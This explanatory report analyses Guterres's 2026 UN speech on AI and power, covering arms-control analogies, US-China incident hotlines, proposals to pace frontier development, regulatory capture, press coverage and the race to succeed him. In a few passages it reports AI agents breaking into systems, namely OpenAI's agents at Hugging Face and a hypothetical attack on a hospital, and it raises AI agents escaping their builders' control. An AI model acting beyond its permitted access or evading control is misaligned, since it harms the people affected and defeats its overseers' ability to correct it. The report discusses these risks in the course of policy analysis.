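The condition that only a few parties be involved holds fairly well for AI, since the United States and China own most of the chips and develop most of the leading models. But several companies in each country would have to comply, and anyone can download an open-weight model that is some months behind the best.

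Counting is harder for AI than for missile launchers, because a count of chips doesn't show what they are calculating, and a stolen model fits on a few disks. A limit on computing would also loosen as methods improved, whereas a launcher cap set in 1972 still meant much the same in 1974. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a cap of 10²⁶ operations per training run would, after two years, permit a model that would take nine times as many operations today.

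State ownership is the condition AI clearly fails. When an American president signed a missile treaty, the missiles belonged to his own armed forces. In an AI treaty, he would be making promises about computers that belong to Google and Microsoft, and he might need Congress to pass a law before he could keep those promises. The reported pause in cryptographic research shows that Washington can restrain its companies when it is worried enough, so private ownership makes a treaty harder but probably not impossible.

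The comparison therefore works much better for hotlines than for caps. For hotlines, it may work even better than Guterres suggested, because AI agents can do things that nobody ordered. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital, the Chinese government would urgently want to know whether the attack was deliberate, and the US government would want it to believe that it wasn't.

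The American and Chinese governments seem to agree. In November 2024 they reached an understanding on AI in nuclear command and control, which Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposed extending to talks on other military uses. On 25 September 2026, three days after Guterres's speech, the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents both governments' accounts, which are nearly identical except that the White House used Trump's term "super intelligence". Guterres can't take much credit for the timing because, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), Trump and President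 Xi Jinping had already agreed in May to start a dialogue.

Commentators disagree about whether the talks should lead to limits. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development somewhat and America's modestly. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this would treat a conversation about shared dangers as an arms-control negotiation.

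Guterres should also worry that nuclear diplomacy entrenched the power of a few states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five nuclear powers, which now hold the five permanent seats on the Security Council. The other states that joined promised never to build nuclear weapons, in return for a promise of help with civilian nuclear energy. The treaty made the world safer, but it also wrote the existing distribution of power into law. A similar AI agreement might leave frontier models to two countries and offer the other 191 UN members support from a fund.

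### Slowing the leaders down

Pacing means slowing some or all AI development to give people time to make it safe. Support for pacing grew quickly inside the industry in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt, as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

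On 28 July employees of the leading labs published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, counted 1,324 signatures within a week, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter did not call for an immediate slowdown. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a request for the means to slow down if that ever becomes necessary.

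The signers wanted the government's help because no company wants to slow down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab would rather that all of them slowed than that all of them raced, but each does better by racing whatever the others do. An agreement to slow down will hold only if breaking it doesn't pay:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

If a lab could gain $2 billion by secretly breaking a pause and the penalty were $10 billion, inspectors would need a better than 20 percent chance of catching the lab to deter it. When nobody can check, the chance is close to zero, and even an enormous penalty won't deter anyone. This is the logic behind Guterres's complaint in September 2026 about "unverifiable" voluntary pauses.

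Amodei published a more detailed plan in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. Evaluators inside a lab could see what its chips were doing, which satellites and chip counts can't show. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposed a general pause.

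If a lab produces a much stronger model every six months, a 75-day wait would lengthen the cycle to about eight and a half months and reduce the pace by almost 30 percent. The effect would be smaller if the lab kept using its older models during the wait.

Who would gain from a 90-day wait depends on which labs waited. If only American labs did, they could lose most of their lead, because the best Chinese open-weight models are only about four months behind. That would spread power, but Washington would hardly accept it. If every lab waited equally, the leaders would keep the same lead. Pacing would then restrain power without spreading it, and the benefit would be more time for researchers and governments to understand the models.

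### Who would control the overseers

Any body strong enough to restrain the leading AI companies would itself hold great power. An official who could block a training run anywhere in the world could favour one country's companies, or let a government build systems that everyone else is forbidden to build. People who dislike their national regulator can vote for a new government or move abroad, but they would have neither option with a global one.

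The more common complaint, which Sacks made when he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", is that safety rules favor incumbents. Complying with them often costs large and small companies about the same amount. If an evaluation cost $10 million per model, it would add 30 percent to the cost of the $33 million training run in the earlier example, but it would equal only about 0.1 percent of the almost $10 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter.

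The large companies have access to the people who would write the rules. In June, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI firms to a working lunch with the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies. Regulation was on the agenda. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* calls the invitation unprecedented.

Supporters of oversight can reply that rules need not apply to everyone. California's law on frontier models covers only those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about four times as many as in the $33 million example, so it doesn't apply to most start-ups. The biggest firms don't all want regulation, either. The chief executives of Nvidia and Meta favour moving at full speed, which would be odd if strict rules simply benefited large companies. Amodei's motives also don't determine whether the rules he proposes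 would work.

But the exemption for smaller developers may not last. As methods improve, dangerous models will take less compute to train, and officials will have to either miss some of them or lower the threshold, which would bring in smaller companies. Open-weight models are an even harder case because their developers can't withdraw them after a failed test. A regulator might therefore forbid their release, which would remove one of the few things that now spread AI's power. Anthropic has said it never advocated such a ban, but Willison also quotes its call for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", one of the ways followers catch up. Anthropic's models are among those that rivals copy, so it has both safety and commercial reasons to want the crackdown.

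The UN bodies that exist in 2026 have too little power to be accused of concentrating it. That charge could be made against the independent oversight that Guterres wants for his framework, and he has not said who would appoint the overseers or what they could forbid. He has pointed to aviation as an industry that earned trust because governments held manufacturers to account. A UN agency sets international standards for aircraft, but national authorities certify the planes, so there is no world regulator for anyone to capture. Common tests for AI could work in the same way, with each country free to repeat them. But aircraft manufacturing is still concentrated. Boeing and Airbus build nearly all the world's large airliners, mostly because developing one costs so much, and no comparable third company has emerged under decades of safety rules.

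## How leaders, the press and commentators responded

Guterres's claim about data, computing capacity and algorithms reached readers mainly through a South African technology site. The big news agencies led with other parts of the speech, and several reports omitted the claim. The leaders who spoke after him argued mostly about who should control AI. President Trump rejected any global control, but he came closest to agreeing with Guterres about how much power AI gives.

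### What the first reports led with

Slodkowski's Reuters report opened with Guterres's call to regulate AI and end wars. The Associated Press changed its emphasis during the day. An early version, carried by Gulf News as *‘Your power isn’t so super’* (2026), began with his plea for "a world built on interdependence". In a version about four hours later, Lederer put power in the headline and described it as the heart of the world's crises. She listed all three shifts and four tests but left out the sentence on data, computing capacity and algorithms.

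Louis, writing for the Indian agency IANS, led with Guterres's warning about people handing power to machines and governments losing it to corporations. He quoted that passage at length and also omitted the sentence about data, computing capacity and algorithms.

Moyo's article led with the concentration of AI power, though its headline was about killer robots. His opening line combines two of Guterres's points by saying that the "rapid concentration" of AI power is outpacing the world's ability to understand and manage the risks. In the words Moyo quotes further down, Guterres called the power highly concentrated and said that it was advancing too fast to understand. He did not say there that it was becoming more concentrated, which is a different claim and would need its own evidence.

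In Chile, El Mostrador's *Guterres alerta sobre una “gran fractura” global y pide gobernar la IA* (2026) led with the division of the world into blocs and the need for AI rules to keep technological power under supervision. In Spain, El Plural's *Guterres, en su discurso inaugural en la Asamblea General de la ONU* (2026) led with the world's widening fractures and the risks to human rights.

The Chinese coverage left the sentence out too. China Daily's *Guterres calls for unity in UNGA address* (2026) led with interdependence and kept Guterres's advice that technological power alone cannot guarantee security. *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), a round-up by the state news agency Xinhua published in Global Times, concentrated on safeguards. The omission is not good evidence of a policy, since the Associated Press also left the sentence out. Much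 of China Daily's article matches the early Associated Press version almost word for word, so the outlets did not all decide independently, and a few agency reporters largely determined what people elsewhere read.

Reporters had ordinary reasons to skip the sentence. It contains no call to action and is less quotable than a line about killer robots. Guterres also used the word "power" so freely that a reporter could cover the theme without that sentence. Lederer, for example, quotes him calling the move to clean energy "one of the most promising shifts in power of our time". Leaving the sentence out changed the argument readers saw, though. Most would have learned that he worried about rogue AI agents and unaccountable companies, but few would have learned that he thought AI was changing what makes a country strong.

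Delegates gave Guterres a standing ovation at the end of his speech. Slodkowski singles out earlier moments of sustained applause, when Guterres supported separate Israeli and Palestinian states, demanded that polluters pay for climate change and called for reform of international institutions. He had championed all three causes throughout his decade in office.

### Trump's opposite conclusion

Trump spoke later the same morning. He rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, though he added that his government would watch the technology closely and try to keep its lead safely and responsibly. He also objected to the name, saying, according to Moyo, "The use of the word artificial makes intelligence fake," and then declared that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

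Before Trump spoke, a White House official told reporters that the president would explain how he was using American power to reshape the world to America's benefit, and would discuss keeping the UN and other "globalist institutions" from infringing on American sovereignty. His speech was therefore hardly an improvised answer to Guterres. Still, the two speeches start from nearly the same premise. Guterres said that AI increasingly determines the balance of power, and Trump said that it decides who wins.

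Guterres wanted those who hold power based on data, computing capacity and algorithms to share information about its dangers and accept oversight, while Trump wanted the United States to hold that power.

The premise may even help Trump's case more than Guterres's. Suppose an agreement would reduce the leading country's chance of staying ahead from 60 to 50 percent and the chance of a disaster from 5 to 3 percent. If that country values staying ahead at 10 and avoiding a disaster at 100, it would lose 1 (a tenth of 10) and gain 2 (a fiftieth of 100) by signing, so it should sign. If it values staying ahead at 50, it would lose 5 and still gain only 2, so it should refuse. Persuading the leading country that AI determines the balance of power raises the value it places on staying ahead, so it has more to lose by accepting the restraint Guterres is asking for.

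Guterres had avoided this problem a week earlier, when he talked about runaway AI as a danger to everyone and hardly mentioned who owned it. That danger is also the basis of his best answer to Trump. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins" assumes that the winner can control it. If AI agents could escape the control of the country that built them, coming first might be worth much less and a disaster might be much worse. The disagreement therefore depends heavily on how likely the third shift Guterres described, from people to machines, is to go badly wrong. It also depends on what an agreement would require. The leading country gives up almost nothing by setting up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and Washington announced one with Beijing three days later.

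### Leaders who wanted a share

President Emmanuel Macron of France accepted that AI confers power and wanted more countries to have it. He said every region should develop its own computing power, language models and AI industry. Each region should also be able to audit AI models itself, without having to trust "a handful of private actors", according to Global Times.

His two requests require very different resources. An audit, in which independent experts test a model for faults, takes far fewer chips than training a frontier model, though it needs skilled people and the developer's cooperation. A region that could never build a competitive model might still learn enough from audits to refuse a bad one. Macron also acknowledged that a race to develop frontier AI was under way and said that France intended to take part. His complaint about a handful of private actors therefore partly reflects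 France's wish to have some of its own companies among them. But he also asked for more international cooperation in sensitive areas, including the use of AI in defence, space and cybersecurity.

Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, was closer to Guterres's view of the technology companies. He accused a few of them of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" while bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel, and said that failing to regulate them would be "an unforgivable historical omission". Macron's focus on capacity and Lula's on rules may reflect their countries' circumstances, since France can hope to compete through a wealthy European market and Brazil is one of the few countries in its region with any AI computing power. Brazil had raised a related concern two years earlier, when its speaker warned the Assembly about knowledge oligopolies.

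South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said AI could drive a new prosperity but would deepen inequality "unless we are properly prepared for it". He promised a global AI hub that would bring together international organisations, development banks, companies and universities. He focused on how to spread the gains and said little against those who hold the power. This is unsurprising, since South Korean firms make much of the memory that AI chips need and the country gains from the demand for computing capacity.

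The prime minister of the Bahamas made the bluntest complaint about dependence, describing "colonisation by data". He and Macron both objected to relying on foreign platforms, but the Bahamas, with some 400,000 people, cannot solve that problem by building its own models. It would need a regional arrangement or enforceable rules.

Xi Jinping and the leaders of India, South Africa and Germany did not attend the meeting. Xi arrived in the United States for a state visit with Trump a day or so after the debate opened. The presidents of the two countries that own most of the world's AI chips therefore met outside the UN that week, which fits Slodkowski's remark that major powers increasingly bypass it. Xinhua's round-up of the opening day quotes no African leader on AI, although Africa has less computing power than any other inhabited continent.

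The Security Council had scheduled a discussion of AI and international security for the day after Guterres's speech, and Gulf News listed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, among those who would brief it. Officials also consult industry about aircraft and medicines, and briefing the council does not come with a vote. Altman's role is therefore weak evidence of the transfer of power Guterres described, though supporters of his argument might see it as a sign of that transfer because the council can authorise wars.

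### Little commentary on the claim itself

Guterres's claim that data, computing capacity and algorithms increasingly determine the balance of power seems to have drawn very little published analysis between late September and early December 2026. Moyo briefly contrasts Guterres's emphasis on cooperation and safeguards with Trump's emphasis on technological leadership. The contrast is fair but incomplete, because Moyo treats the speeches as simple opposites and leaves out what they have in common.

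Many people argued about AI and power that autumn, but most were responding to someone other than Guterres. David Sacks, for example, was criticizing a plan by Anthropic's chief executive when he complained of regulatory capture. Political scientists such as Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman had worked out much of the case for and against Guterres's claim before he made it.

Nobody with a reputation at stake seems to have defended or attacked Guterres's warning in public, and his own standing may partly explain why. Critics say he lacks influence with the big powers, having fallen out with both Washington and Moscow, according to The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026). He was also about three months from leaving office, so analysts had little reason to treat an abstract sentence in his farewell as a guide to what any institution would do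 next.

### The candidates to succeed him

At a televised event on 23 July, two months before the speech, a moderator from Bloomberg questioned six candidates for Guterres's job. The moderator said that private companies, not governments, now make many of the decisions that matter most to the world, and asked what a Secretary-General should do about it. The question was very close to the second shift in Guterres's speech. The United Nations' *UN Town Hall*, an automatic transcript, records the candidates' answers.

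None of the six disputed the premise or proposed that governments take those decisions back. Macky Sall, a former president of Senegal, turned to development finance and said the private sector would have a major role. María Fernanda Espinosa of Ecuador described companies as a source of the investment, jobs and technology that developing countries need. Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett, Guyana's ambassador to the UN, wanted a framework for AI that would address young people's fears about their jobs without stifling innovation. Michelle Bachelet, twice president of Chile, came closest to Guterres's view. She saw the Secretary-General as a convener who would also help produce clear rules that both companies and governments have to follow.

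Rafael Grossi, the Argentine head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, was the most sceptical of top-down control. He said developers build the leading models "in a very diffuse way" across different jurisdictions, which makes heavy international regulation extremely difficult. This in effect contradicts Guterres, who describes the industry as highly concentrated. Grossi has a point about the number of legal systems involved, but nearly all the leading models come from two countries.

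When the moderator asked whether he would support a system for verifying autonomous weapons, Grossi replied that one like the nuclear system "would be an illusion". His agency's method, he explained, depends on the "material balance of tangible things". Its inspectors do a kind of bookkeeping:

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 20 and ships 15, inspectors should find 105. If they find 103, someone has to explain the missing two. This method doesn't work for software, because a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place, so inspectors would find nothing missing. Of the three resources Guterres listed, inspectors could track chips this way, but not data or algorithms.

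Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who leads the UN's trade body, called for "polylateralism", in which companies, scientists and civil society take part alongside governments. She also praised the scientific work on AI that Guterres had convened. She spoke most strongly about states, saying that a multipolar world without multilateral cooperation would drift towards fragmentation and that the UN began because "the great powers thought that they needed restraint". This is very close to what Guterres would say about networked multipolarity in September, but she did not connect it to AI.

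Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, entered the race later. Geo News' *Lana Nusseibeh* (2026) describes her campaign for reform and her promise to work for peace. Her programme has eight themes that run "from peace to artificial intelligence", according to Al Bayan's *8 محاور في رؤية لانا نسيبة لمستقبل الأمم المتحدة* (2026). Including AI does not necessarily mean that she shares Guterres's view of who holds too much of it.

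By 4 December the Security Council had still not chosen anyone. A winner needs at least nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member, after which the General Assembly makes the appointment. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) gives these results for the tenth informal poll, held on 30 November:

| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members discouraging |
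|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan had enough support but faced two possible vetoes. Nusseibeh was one vote short and faced only one possible veto, down from three in the previous poll. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, a think tank on conflict prevention, said most diplomats were now focused on these two candidates.

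This procedure gives every candidate a reason to be careful when discussing AI and power. The United States and China lead in AI, and either can veto a candidate. Someone who campaigned against the concentration of computing power would depend on the governments that have most of it to get the job. Grynspan and Bachelet may have kept to convening and partnership because they believe in them, but those themes were also less likely to provoke a veto.

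If the Security Council does not agree on a successor by 31 December, the UN may have to extend Guterres's term or find a caretaker, and its Charter has no rule for either. Daniel Safran-Hon, a former UN official, told Reuters that without a Secretary-General the organisation could not make senior appointments or handle its budget.
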